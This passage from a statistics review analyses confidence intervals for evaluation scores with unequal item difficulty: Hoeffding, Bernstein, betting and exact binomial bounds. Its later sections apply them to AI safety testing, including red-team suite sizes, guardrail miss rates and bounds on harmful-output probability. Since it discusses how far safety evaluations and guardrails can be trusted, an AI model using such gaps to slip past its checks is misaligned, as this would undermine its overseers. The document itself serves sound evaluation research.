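The study's supplement derives the Hoeffding interval for scores between a and b, but its last line mistakenly leaves b − a unsquared under the square root. The line before it, (b − a)² ln(2/α) = 2nt², is correct and makes the half-width t proportional to b − a. The two formulas agree for scores between 0 and 1, so the study's widths are unaffected. On a scale from 0 to 100, the misprinted formula would make the interval ten times too narrow, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

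For accuracy on 10 cases, median coverage was close to 95% for the Wilson interval, 91% for the percentile bootstrap, and 88% for a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness. The differences mattered only for samples smaller than 25. For the average Dice score on 10 cases, coverage was 92.5% for the t interval and 88% to 89% for the bootstrap versions. The outlining metrics with the most skewed scores needed the largest samples before coverage approached 95%.

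Some individual results were much worse than these medians. On a set of skin-lesion images in which 98% belong to the same class, the percentile bootstrap interval from 50 cases contained the true accuracy only 57% to 59% of the time for six models, all with an accuracy of about 0.98. André and colleagues link these failures to class imbalance, but an accuracy so close to 1 is enough to produce them. A model that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of a perfect score on 50 cases, which again gives an interval of zero width.

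### Why unequal item means make the normal interval too wide

In both sets of simulations, the scores within a test all came from one distribution. A real test has a fixed list of items with different means, which affects the normal interval in the opposite direction.

Write σ_i² for the variance of the score on item i. The variance of X̄ is Σσ_i²/n², so V would ideally estimate the average variance Σσ_i²/n. To find what it does estimate, expand the sum of squares:

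Σ(X_i − X̄)² = ΣX_i² − nX̄².

The expected value of X_i² is σ_i² + μ_i², and the expected value of X̄² is μ̄² + Σσ_i²/n². Therefore

E[Σ(X_i − X̄)²] = Σσ_i² + Σμ_i² − nμ̄² − Σσ_i²/n
= (n − 1)/n · Σσ_i² + Σ(μ_i − μ̄)²,

and dividing by n − 1 gives

E[V] = Σσ_i²/n + Σ(μ_i − μ̄)²/(n − 1).

The first term is the average variance. The second is the excess, which measures how much the items differ in difficulty and does not contribute to the variation in X̄ when the developer reruns the same test.

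For the 100 items, half with mean 0.9 and half with mean 0.1, the average variance is 0.09 and the excess is 16/99, or 0.16, so the expected value of V is about 0.25. The normal half-width is then 9.8 points, 1.67 times the 5.9 points needed for 95% coverage, and the interval contains the average mean in 99.8% of runs. For the developer's mix of 1,000 questions, with means of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.2, the half-width is 2.8 points when 2.0 would be enough.

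Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the excess stays the same relative to the average variance. Wilson and bootstrap intervals have the same problem on right-or-wrong scores. All three methods depend only on the number of right answers, so each gives the same interval for a score of 50 out of 100 whether every item is a coin flip or the model always gets the same 50 right and the other 50 wrong.

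Running each item twice distinguishes the two cases. If X and X′ are independent scores on the same item, the expected value of (X − X′)²/2 is σ_i², so averaging it over the items estimates the average variance without the excess from unequal means. In the 0.9/0.1 example, two runs give 200 scores. The half-width for their average is 4.2 points with this estimate, 6.9 with the ordinary sample variance, and 9.6 with Hoeffding's inequality.

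## Can a guaranteed interval be shorter when scores vary little?

Hoeffding's interval is equally wide whether the scores are scattered or nearly identical, which André and colleagues call a drawback. Several other methods give shorter intervals that are still guaranteed at every sample size. Some of these guarantees cover the average mean of items with unequal means, but others assume that all scores have the same mean.

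### Inverting the relative-entropy bound

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 test prompts, so X̄ = 0.02 when a harmful answer scores 1. Hoeffding's interval for the harm rate runs from 0 to 0.063. The relative-entropy bound, which is tighter near 0 and 1, gives an interval containing every p for which

n · D(X̄‖p) < ln(2/α).

Let r be the value above μ̄ at which n·D(r‖μ̄) equals ln(2/α). Since D(x‖μ̄) grows as x rises above μ̄, the interval lies wholly above μ̄ only if X̄ ≥ r, and the bound limits the probability of that to e^{−n·D(r‖μ̄)} = α/2. The same argument limits the probability that the interval lies wholly below μ̄ to α/2. The bound holds for independent scores with any mix of means, so the interval covers μ̄ with probability at least 1 − α without further assumptions.

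A computer finds the two ends by trying values of p. For 20 harmful answers in 1,000, the interval runs from 1.0% to 3.5%, which is less than half as wide as Hoeffding's. With no harmful answers, D(0‖p) is −ln(1 − p), so the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^{1/n}, which is 0.37% here, compared with 4.3% for Hoeffding's. The gain is small for the developer's score of 72%, where the interval runs from 68.0% to 75.7% and Hoeffding's runs from 67.7% to 76.3%.

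The relative-entropy interval depends on the scores only through their average. Suppose a grader gives 1,000 essays partial credit, and the scores average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Right-or-wrong scores with the same average would have a standard deviation of 0.40. The interval is 0.764 to 0.833 in both cases, because it must hold even for the most spread-out scores with that average.

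### Bernstein's and Bennett's inequalities

A bound that uses the variance can do better. The centred score Y = X − μ lies between −1 and 1. For every k ≥ 2, Y^k is then at most Y², so E[Y^k] is at most the variance σ². Putting this into the series for the moment generating function gives, for positive h,

E[e^{hY}] ≤ 1 + σ²(h²/2 + h³/6 + …) = 1 + σ²(e^h − 1 − h) ≤ e^{σ²(e^h − 1 − h)}.

The last step uses 1 + x ≤ e^x. Multiplying the factors for n independent items adds the exponents, so only the average variance v = Σσ_i²/n remains:

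Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ e^{−n(ht − v(e^h − 1 − h))}.

The best h is ln(1 + t/v), which gives the inequality that George Bennett published in 1962:

Pr[X̄ ≥ μ̄ + t] ≤ e^{−nv·H(t/v)}, with H(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

As with Hoeffding's inequality, the item means can all differ, and so can the variances.

Bernstein's version is slightly weaker but easier to solve for t. Since k! is at least 2·3^{k−2}, the series for e^h − 1 − h is at most h²/(2(1 − h/3)) when h is below 3. Write L = ln(1/α). The bound then equals α at

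t = L/(nh) + vh/(2(1 − h/3)).

Choose h so that h/(1 − h/3) = √(2L/(nv)). The two fractions become √(vL/(2n)) + L/(3n) and √(vL/(2n)), and so, with probability at least 1 − α,

X̄ − μ̄ ≤ √(2vL/n) + L/(3n).

*Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* (Maurer and Pontil, 2009) gives Bennett's inequality in this form. For a two-sided interval, L becomes ln(2/α).

The variance term shrinks like 1/√n and the other term like 1/n. They are equal when nv, the total variance of all n scores, is L/18, or about 0.2 for a two-sided 95% interval. If errors are rare and every item has the same mean, this means about 0.2 expected errors in the whole test. With v = 0.0001, going from 100 scores to 1,000 makes the interval about 7 times narrower. Going from 100,000 to a million makes it only 3.5 times narrower, close to the factor of √10 ≈ 3.2 by which Hoeffding's interval narrows with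 any tenfold increase in n.

When v is 1/4, the leading term √(2vL/n) equals Hoeffding's half-width, so knowing the variance doesn't shorten the interval for items with mean 0.5. In the harmful-answer example, a variance of 0.0196 would give 2.0% ± 1.3 points, but the developer doesn't know the variance.

### Estimating the variance from the scores

Maurer and Pontil replace v with the sample variance V, at a price. Their two-sided interval at confidence 1 − α is

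X̄ ± ( √(2V ln(4/α)/n) + 7 ln(4/α)/(3(n − 1)) ).

The proof of each one-sided limit has two parts, each with its own share of the allowed failure probability. One part is Bennett's inequality. The other is a bound on how far the sample variance can fall below its expectation. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√E[V] ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)).

Putting this into the variance term of Bennett's inequality adds at most 2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1). Together with the existing ln(1/δ)/(3n), that makes the 7/3 in the formula. Splitting the failure probability between the two parts turns ln(1/α) into ln(2/α) for a one-sided limit, and splitting it again between the two sides gives ln(4/α). (Both sides can share the same variance bound, so ln(3/α) is also enough.)

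For the essays, V is 0.01 and ln(4/0.05) is 4.38. The two terms are 0.0094 and 0.0102, which add up to a half-width of 0.020, so the interval runs from 78.0% to 82.0%. It is less than half as wide as Hoeffding's interval, which runs from 75.7% to 84.3%, but more than three times as wide as the normal interval.

The next table gives 95% half-widths for 1,000 scores. The "estimated" column assumes that the sample variance happens to equal the average variance v.

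| Average variance v | Variance known | Variance estimated | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.043 |

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that estimating the variance widens the interval relatively little. That is right for very long tests, where the half-width grows by 9%, but for 1,000 scores with a variance of 0.01 the half-width doubles. The textbook also reports a slight improvement that changes n − 1 to n in the last term for n ≥ 5.

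On short tests, the formula's last term dominates. With 100 right-or-wrong questions, the formula gives a shorter interval than Hoeffding's only if the model gets at most one question wrong or at most one right. For right-or-wrong scores, the relative-entropy interval is always shorter than this one. In the harmful-answer example, this formula gives 0 to 4.3%, while the relative-entropy interval is 1.0% to 3.5%. Estimating the variance is therefore useful mainly for partial credit. For a typical Dice score in the study by André and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.22, a half-width of 5 points requires 495 cases with this formula and 738 with Hoeffding's.

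### Unequal means and the sample variance

Maurer and Pontil prove the empirical Bernstein bound for independent scores with different distributions, though many textbooks state it for identically distributed scores. The proof requires only that the average variance v be at most the expected sample variance E[V]. Unequal item means can only increase E[V], so the interval still covers μ̄.

However, the inflation makes the interval wider than necessary. For 1,000 items, half with mean 0.9 and half with mean 0.1, the half-width is 5.7 points, compared with 4.3 for Hoeffding.

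Running every item twice removes most of this loss, as it does for the normal interval. For right-or-wrong scores, the expected share of items on which the two runs disagree is 2v, so in the 0.9/0.1 mix they disagree on about 180 of the 1,000 items. By the relative-entropy bound, with failure probability 2.5%, the expected share is at most 21.5%, so v is at most 0.107. Using that limit in Bernstein's inequality, with the other 2.5% split between the two sides, gives a half-width of 2.2 points for the average of all 2,000 scores, compared with 3.0 from Hoeffding's inequality and 3.8 from the empirical Bernstein formula.

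### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build intervals from an imagined gamble. To test whether the mean could be m, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the scores will come out higher than m. Each score multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(X_i − m),

where λ is the size of the bet. Keeping λ between 0 and 1/m ensures that the wealth never goes below zero. With m = 0.5 and λ = 1, a right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5.

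If every score has mean m, each factor has expected value 1, and so does the final wealth. By Markov's inequality, the wealth then reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so a gambler whose wealth reaches 1/α can reject m. A two-sided interval needs a second gambler, who bets on low scores with factors 1 + λ(m − X_i). Each gambler then rejects m if their wealth reaches 2/α, which is 40 at 95% confidence. The interval consists of the candidate means that neither gambler rejects.

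The Chernoff method also fits this description, with factors e^{λ(X_i − m) − λ²/8}. By Hoeffding's lemma, their expected value is at most 1. It is usually below 1, so the gambler needlessly loses wealth on average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that a suitable straight-line bet always leaves at least as much wealth as the exponential. With at least 40 ln(2/α) scores (148 at 95% confidence), the resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's.

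Now let the item means differ, and suppose m is the true average mean. If λ is the same for all items and the developer fixes it before seeing any scores, independence gives

E[Π(1 + λ(X_i − m))] = Π(1 + λ(μ_i − m)) ≤ (1 + λ(μ̄ − m))^n = 1.

This is the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, which applies because no factor is negative. So a constant bet λ remains valid for the average mean, provided the gambler looks at the wealth only after all n scores. The bet can differ for each candidate m.

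With the choice λ = (e^h − 1)/(1 − m + me^h), each factor becomes

1 + λ(x − m) = (1 − x + xe^h)/(1 − m + me^h).

The numerator is the straight line from the proof of Hoeffding's lemma, which lies on or above e^{hx}. The final wealth is therefore at least as large as the quantity used to derive the relative-entropy bound, and the two are equal when every answer is scored right or wrong. If h is chosen in advance for each m, the betting interval is never wider than the relative-entropy interval, and it can be narrower when some answers get partial credit.

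When scores vary little, larger bets shorten the interval. Since ln(1 + x) is about x − x²/2, the half-width is roughly L/(nλ) + λV/2, with L = ln(2/α). This is smallest at λ = √(2L/(nV)). If the developer expects a standard deviation of 0.10 for the essay scores, perhaps from an earlier test, then λ is 0.86 and the half-width is about 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the empirical Bernstein interval and 0.6 for the normal one. A wrong guess widens the interval but leaves it valid. With a guess of 0.20, the half-width is about 1.1 points. Unequal means still widen the interval, because the scores' distances from m include the differences between items.

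The developer may not need to guess. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gambler can pick the best constant λ after seeing the scores and still reject m when the wealth reaches 1/α. The theorem assumes independent scores whose means are all at most m. For right-or-wrong scores, the wealth with the best λ is e^{n·D(X̄‖m)} when X̄ is above m, so the relative-entropy bound covers such scores even when only the average of their means is m.

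### When the bets change between items

The interval that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend adjusts its bets as the scores come in. Before item i, the gambler estimates the variance from the earlier scores and sets

λ_i = √(2 ln(2/α)/(n·σ̂²_{i−1})),

with a cap that keeps the wealth positive. The scores don't have to be independent or identically distributed, but each must have the same mean μ given the earlier ones. According to their Proposition 2, that condition holds exactly when the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 under every permitted betting rule.

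A test with unequal item means violates it. Take 100 right-or-wrong items, the first 50 with mean 0.9 and the last 50 with mean 0.1, so that μ̄ = 0.5. The gambler tests m = 0.5 with λ = 1 on the first 50 items and bets nothing on the rest. On a typical run, with 45 right answers in the first half, the wealth reaches

1.5^45 × 0.5^5 ≈ 2.6 million.

The gambler rejects 0.5, the true average mean, whenever at least 35 of the first 50 answers are right, which happens in all but about 2 of every 100,000 runs. A nominal 95% interval would therefore almost never contain 0.5. With λ = 1 on all 100 items, the expected final wealth is (1.4 × 0.6)^50, or about 0.0002.

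The problem in this example arises even though the bets don't depend on the scores. A simpler interval from the same paper shows why. It uses the exponential factors with changing bets, and its centre is Σλ_iX_i/Σλ_i, a weighted average of the scores. When the item means differ, the interval covers the average of the means weighted the same way, which is 0.9 if the gambler bets only on the first half.

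Benchmarks often list easy questions first. The recommended interval also drops every candidate that either gambler could have rejected at any point during the test. On the sorted list above, a typical run would eliminate 0.5 after roughly 15 to 20 questions, while the model was still getting 90% right. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas simulate data that switch partway through from scores with a small variance to coin flips, but the mean stays at 1/2 throughout.

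Shuffling the questions doesn't fully restore the guarantee. Suppose a test has two items in random order, one that the model always gets right and one that it always gets wrong. The gambler tests m = 0.5 and skips the first item. If the model gets it wrong, it is sure to get the next one right, so the gambler bets λ = 2 and doubles the wealth. If the model gets it right, the gambler stops. The expected wealth is 1.5 instead of 1. The effect is presumably small on a long test with sensible bets, but the proof no longer applies. Drawing each question at random from the full list, with repeats allowed, does restore the guarantee, because every score then has mean μ̄ whatever came before. However, the numbers of easy and hard questions are then no longer fixed.

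The same issue comes up when two forecasters are compared over time, as in weather forecasting. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) distinguishes a strong null hypothesis, that one forecaster is no better at any step, from a weak one, that it is no better on average. Rejecting the strong null shows only that the forecaster did better at some step, and it may still have been worse on average. The paper therefore develops a separate test for the average.

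### Newer intervals

*Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives a better betting rule, with an interval whose width approaches that of the normal interval as n grows, at least for identically distributed scores. Each bet depends on the current wealth, the estimated variance and the number of scores still to come. In the paper's simulations, the interval is shorter than earlier betting intervals for all sufficiently large n. The guarantee again assumes that every score has the same mean given the past, and the bets change from item to item, so it doesn't extend to a fixed list of unequal items.

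Ming and colleagues study an interval that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005, which doesn't depend on the order of the scores. To get the lower limit, add a zero to the n scores and average the n + 1 numbers with random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The lower limit is the value that this random average falls below with probability α/2. Its validity was a conjecture until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026. In the simulations by Ming and colleagues, it was the shortest interval in every setting. (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas found their own about equally short, and shorter still with an added random draw.)

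Gaffke's interval has a different target when means are unequal. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) shows that for independent scores the lower limit is valid for the largest item mean, and that no other valid lower limit for this target is higher if it ranks the samples in the same way. For the items with means 0.9 and 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the lower limit is below 0.9 with the stated confidence, but it does not directly bound the average of 0.5. By the reversed-score argument, the upper limit is valid for the smallest mean, 0.1. For right-or-wrong scores, Gaffke's interval is the same as the Clopper–Pearson interval, the standard exact interval for a binomial success rate.

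## Do exact binomial intervals work when success rates differ?

Most of the guaranteed intervals above replace the chance of a large deviation with an upper bound on it. For right-or-wrong items with equal success rates, a computer can calculate the chance itself, because the number of right answers S then has a binomial distribution. C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson based a confidence interval on this in 1934. Write B(n, p) for the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability p. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from p_L to p_U, where

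Pr[B(n, p_L) ≥ S] = α/2 and Pr[B(n, p_U) ≤ S] = α/2,

except that p_L is 0 when S = 0 and p_U is 1 when S = n.

For the developer's 720 right answers out of 1,000, the exact 95% interval is 69.1% to 74.8%. That is almost as short as the normal interval and about a third shorter than Hoeffding's. For 20 harmful answers in 1,000, the exact interval is 1.2% to 3.1%, compared with 1.0% to 3.5% from the relative-entropy bound. *COIN* offers Hoeffding's inequality as a faster substitute for the exact limit, but this saves little computation, since the exact limit takes one call to a standard library function.

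*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which uses the lower limit to certify the reliability of AI agents, gives a short proof that the interval works when the rates are equal. Let p be the true rate and α the failure probability of a one-sided lower limit. The tail probability Pr[B(n, p) ≥ x] falls as x rises, so there is a smallest count x* at which it drops below α. The lower limit exceeds p exactly when S reaches x*, which happens with probability less than α.

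Since S can only be a whole number, that probability is often well below α. With 10 items, p = 0.5 and α = 5%, the chance of 8 or more successes is 5.5% and the chance of 9 or more is 1.1%. So x* is 9, and the limit misses in 1.1% of runs. Bowyer and colleagues call the interval exact but often conservative.

### The lower limit after one success

If the item means differ, S no longer has a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's 1956 theorem shows that the chance that S reaches x* is no larger than the binomial chance, provided x* is at least one more than the expected count nμ̄. At 95% confidence, this condition fails only when x* = 1, where the average mean is so low that even one success would be surprising.

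Mattner and Tasto showed that the one-sided interval fails because of this exception. After one success, its lower limit is 1 − (1 − α)^{1/n}, which is 0.0513% for 100 items and α = 5%. Suppose the model has a 5.12% chance on one item and no chance on the other 99. The average mean is 0.0512%, so the limit is too high whenever the model gets that one item right. This happens 5.12% of the time, more than the allowed 5%. If all 100 items had a mean of 0.0512%, the chance of any success would be 4.99%.

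The damage is small. In the worst case, the true coverage of a 95% limit is

1 − n(1 − 0.95^{1/n}),

which is 94.94% for two items and falls towards 1 + ln 0.95, or 94.87%, as n grows. Longer tests don't remove the error, but it never exceeds 0.13 percentage points.

To make the interval valid, the lower limit after one success must be reduced from 1 − (1 − α)^{1/n} to α/n, or 0.05% in the example. The chance of at least one success is at most the sum of the item means, nμ̄, so it is below α whenever μ̄ is below α/n. A higher limit could fail because a single item could carry all the probability, as above. After two or more successes, the ordinary binomial limit remains valid for any confidence level of at least 75%.

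Similarly, the upper limit needs a correction only when all items but one succeed, and it then rises to 1 − α/n. Upper limits are mainly used to bound the rate of rare failures, and they need no correction there because the failures are what is counted as successes.

A developer who must show that the average mean is at least 70% can therefore use the exact limit for any mix of items. With 1,000 questions and α = 5%, the developer needs 725 right answers, compared with 739 under Hoeffding's inequality.

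The same flaw appears when a tester samples without replacement. Suppose one prompt in a pool of 1,000 always produces a harmful answer and the others never do. A tester who draws 51 prompts has a 5.1% chance of drawing that one. If so, the lower limit on the harm rate is 0.1005%, which is above the true rate of 0.1%.

### Why the two-sided interval survives

A two-sided 95% interval allows each end to fail 2.5% of the time. When the means are unequal, the lower end can fail slightly more often, about 2.53% of the time. But this happens only when the average mean is close to zero, and there the upper end can't fail, because even a run with no successes gives an upper limit far above the true value. The total failure rate there stays near 2.5%, well within the 5% allowed. Mattner and Tasto prove that, for every mix of items, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval contains the average mean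 at least as often as its confidence level states, provided that level is 50% or more.

So the coverage guarantee holds for the developer's interval of 69.1% to 74.8%, and intervals built this way usually contain μ̄ more often than the guarantee requires. For example, with 100 items, half with mean 0.9 and half with mean 0.1, the 95% interval misses μ̄ in fewer than 0.2% of runs.

Not all other exact binomial intervals keep their stated coverage when success rates differ. Theodore Sterne's interval (1954) excludes a value of p when the observed count belongs to a set of the least likely counts under p, with total probability α or less. For two items with means 5.06% and 0, its coverage at the 95% level is 94.94%.

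R. A. Agnew pointed out the failure of the one-sided interval in 1974 and proposed a lower limit of zero after one success, which is valid but lower than necessary. Later papers still claimed that the ordinary one-sided limits work for unequal rates, including a 1979 study of a cancer treatment and a 2010 report on biometric data from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Mattner and Tasto trace the mistake to a remark in Hoeffding's 1956 paper that the usual binomial tests can also be used for an average success probability. That is true of tests whose cut-off lies at least one success beyond the expected count. But a confidence interval combines tests for every possible p, and for a tiny p the test rejects after a single success, which is less than one beyond the expected count.

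Bancal and Sekatski give a lower limit that is valid at every confidence level. First compute

α* = Pr[B(n, (S − 1)/n) ≥ S].

The lower limit is then

- 0, if S = 0;
- the p for which Pr[B(n, p) ≥ S] = α, if S > 0 and α ≤ α*;
- X̄ − (1 − α)/(n(1 − α*)), if S > 0 and α > α*.

After one success, α* is 0 and the last line gives α/n. After two or more, α* is at least 25%, so for α up to 25% the formula gives the ordinary Clopper–Pearson limit. The formula is also optimal in that range, meaning that among lower limits that never fall as the score rises, no other is higher at any score. For larger α, finding the best possible limit requires a search over up to n expressions, and the formula may give a slightly lower limit.

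Exact binomial intervals improve most on Hoeffding's inequality for scores near 0 or 100%. With 10 successes in 100, Hoeffding's lower limit is above zero only if α is greater than about 14%, while the exact lower limit at α = 5% is about 5.5%.

### When nothing fails

Safety tests often end with no failures at all. Let a score of 1 now mean a failure, so that μ_i is the failure rate on item i. The chance of a clean run is the product of the n factors 1 − μ_i, and it satisfies

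Π(1 − μ_i) ≤ (1 − μ̄)^n.

This again follows from the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, since the factors 1 − μ_i are nonnegative and average 1 − μ̄.

Now set the upper limit after a clean run at

U = 1 − α^{1/n}.

If the average failure rate μ̄ were above U, the chance of a clean run, which is at most (1 − μ̄)^n, would be less than α. The limit is therefore valid for any mix of failure rates. Equal rates are the worst case because they make a clean run most likely. With 300 items and an average failure rate of 1%, the probability of a clean run is 4.9% if every item has the same rate, and 1.6% if six items fail half the time and the rest never fail.

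The table compares this exact limit with Hoeffding's, both one-sided at 95% confidence.

| Clean trials | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 71% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 27% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.4% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 2.7% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 2.2% |

The exact limit shrinks like 1/n, while Hoeffding's shrinks like 1/√n. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure using the exact limit, or about 1.5 million using Hoeffding's inequality. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* derives the 2,995 figure for false alarms in a detector of AI-written text. If one trial fails, the exact limit requires about 4,700 trials, and if two fail, about 6,300.

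The exact limit can be approximated by 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Since 1 − e^{−x} is at most x, the limit is at most ln(1/α)/n, and for α = 0.05 the numerator is ln 20, which is almost exactly 3.

Computer scientists who verify randomised systems often use Hoeffding's inequality where the exact Clopper–Pearson interval would be narrower. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) surveys methods that use simulations to estimate the probability of each possible step of a system. In its example, a die shows no ones in five throws. At 90% confidence, Hoeffding's interval for the chance of a one is 0 to 0.55, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0 to 0.45. Better intervals and knowledge of the system's structure together cut the number of simulations by a factor of up to about 100.

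### Turning partial credit into right or wrong

The binomial distribution describes counts, so the exact interval doesn't apply directly to partial credit. A coin flip can convert the scores. For each score X between 0 and 1, draw a random number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and set Y = 1 if U ≤ X and Y = 0 otherwise. An essay with a score of 0.8 becomes a 1 with probability 0.8. Averaging over the possible scores gives

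Pr[Y = 1] = E[X],

so Y is a right-or-wrong score with the same mean as X. *A Link between Binomial Parameters and Means of Bounded Random Variables* (2008) uses this identity to build Clopper–Pearson intervals for any bounded score. If a score runs from 0 to c, the analyst divides it by c first and multiplies the ends of the interval by c afterwards. With independent flips, each item keeps its own mean, so the two-sided interval still covers μ̄ when the means differ.

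The flips add noise. For 1,000 essays with an average score of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, they typically move the average by about 1.2 percentage points. If they produce 800 ones, the exact 95% binomial interval is 77.4% to 82.4%. Without the flips, the relative-entropy interval was 76.4% to 83.3% and the empirical Bernstein interval was 78.0% to 82.0%.

Two analysts with the same essays will also get different intervals. Each interval is valid as long as the analyst flips a coin once per score and doesn't flip again to get a better interval.

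If every harm score is zero, the binomial limit applies without coin flips to round the scores to 0 or 1. A score between 0 and 1 with mean μ is above zero with probability at least μ, so the chance that every score is zero is at most Π(1 − μ_i), and the upper limit 1 − α^{1/n} still holds.

### Rare failures of language models

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the zero-failure limit to eight test suites for language models. A clean run on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can show at best that the failure rate is below 0.57%. For the largest suite, with 2,100 items, the limit is 0.14%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time. A clean run on AdvBench is therefore poor evidence that a rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.05%, because it is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower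 one.

Kaur concludes that existing suites are large enough to rule out failure rates around 1% but far too small for rare and catastrophic failures. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 clean prompts, while ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. These figures hold only if the test prompts produce failures about as often as real use does, and Kaur found that two of the suites look quite unlike a sample of ordinary user queries.

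Calculating the limit takes only the number of failures and the number of trials, but developers seldom publish both. Kaur checked nine public safety documents and found only one harm rate with exact figures, 4 flagged prompts out of 328 in the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt and counted prompts, so the interval doesn't apply to the rate of harmful responses, which is closer to what a user would experience.

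A system can fail a small test even if it made almost no mistakes. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) certifies rules for when a model should decline to answer only if the exact upper limit on each of two error rates is below a tolerance. A rule with no errors in 41 trials had an upper limit of 7%, which met the 15% tolerance for that error. Another rule made one error in 28 trials (3.6%) but failed because its upper limit was 16%.

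In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, the evaluator raised no false signals on 20 control components. The upper limit on its false-signal rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance chosen in advance, so the evaluator passed. The paper does not claim that the rate is zero.

The n in these formulas has to count the trials that could have failed in the relevant way. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) bounds the share of attacks that a language model misses when it screens requests. Only the malicious examples count toward n, so adding 10,000 harmless requests would not lower the bound. Like most of this work, it assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which makes the number of missed attacks binomial.

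*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tests whether a new version of an agent beats another version. It uses a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit for the new version's share of wins on the tasks that only one version passes. Unequal success rates can make this kind of limit invalid, but the method relies on it only when it exceeds one half. After a single win, the limit is always far below one half, so the flaw has no effect in that case.

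Repeated runs of the same prompt fit the binomial model best, since every trial has the same success probability. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses for each combination of prompt and settings, and found failures in every model tested and harmful responses at every temperature. It warns against relying on three or fewer samples. Three safe answers to one prompt give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 63% on its failure rate, and a prompt that fails half the time still gives three safe answers one time in eight.

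### Lower bounds without sampling error

A run with no failures always gives a lower bound of zero, so sampling alone can't show that a very unlikely harmful answer is possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gets a positive lower bound from the model's own probabilities.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its possible answers to a prompt form a tree, and the probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities along the way. The method builds part of this tree. When a given classifier classifies a partial answer as harmful, the method counts every continuation as harmful too, adds the probability of reaching that point to a running total, and stops exploring the branch. The harmful branches don't overlap,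 so their total can't exceed the true probability of harm. This lower bound is certain and has no confidence level attached.

The full tree is far too large to build, so the method searches the most probable harmful branches first. It averages the model's internal activations separately over 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers and uses the difference as a "harmful direction". It then extends partial answers that are probable and whose activations point in that direction. A poor choice of direction wastes computation but can't make the bound false.

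Nazeri and colleagues gave this search and ordinary sampling the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens. For a prompt asking how to make an explosive, sampling from Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1 produced no harmful answers, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer was 0 to 5.2%. The search gave a lower bound of 4 × 10^{−7} on that probability. With Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the interval was 0 to 26% and the lower bound was 2 × 10^{−14}. The largest lower bound they report for any prompt is about one in a million.

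For Llama, the probability of harm is between one in 2.4 million and one in 19. The upper end is high mainly because 1,000 tokens is enough for very few answers. Judging from the limits, Llama gave about 70 answers and Phi-4 about 12. About 3,700 answers, none of them harmful, would bring the upper end of the two-sided interval down to 0.1%.

In the three experiments with a stated classifier, the classifier was a short list of forbidden words. Once an answer contains a listed word, it counts as harmful however it continues, as the proof requires, but this is a crude definition of harm. One answer to a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi warned that this was illegal, but counted as harmful because it then named a common networking package. The lower bounds are sound for the probability that an answer contains a listed word, but how much danger that represents depends on the list.

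*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers. It alters the model's activations so that harmful answers become more common, samples from the altered model, and weights each harmful answer by how much more or less likely it is under the original model. This needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail, but Nazeri and colleagues point out that such estimates carry no guarantee. The exact binomial interval doesn't supply one because the weighted scores can take values other than 0 and 1, and neither does Hoeffding's inequality, because a weight can be very large when the altered model gives an answer much less often than the original does.

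## Which quantity does the interval cover?

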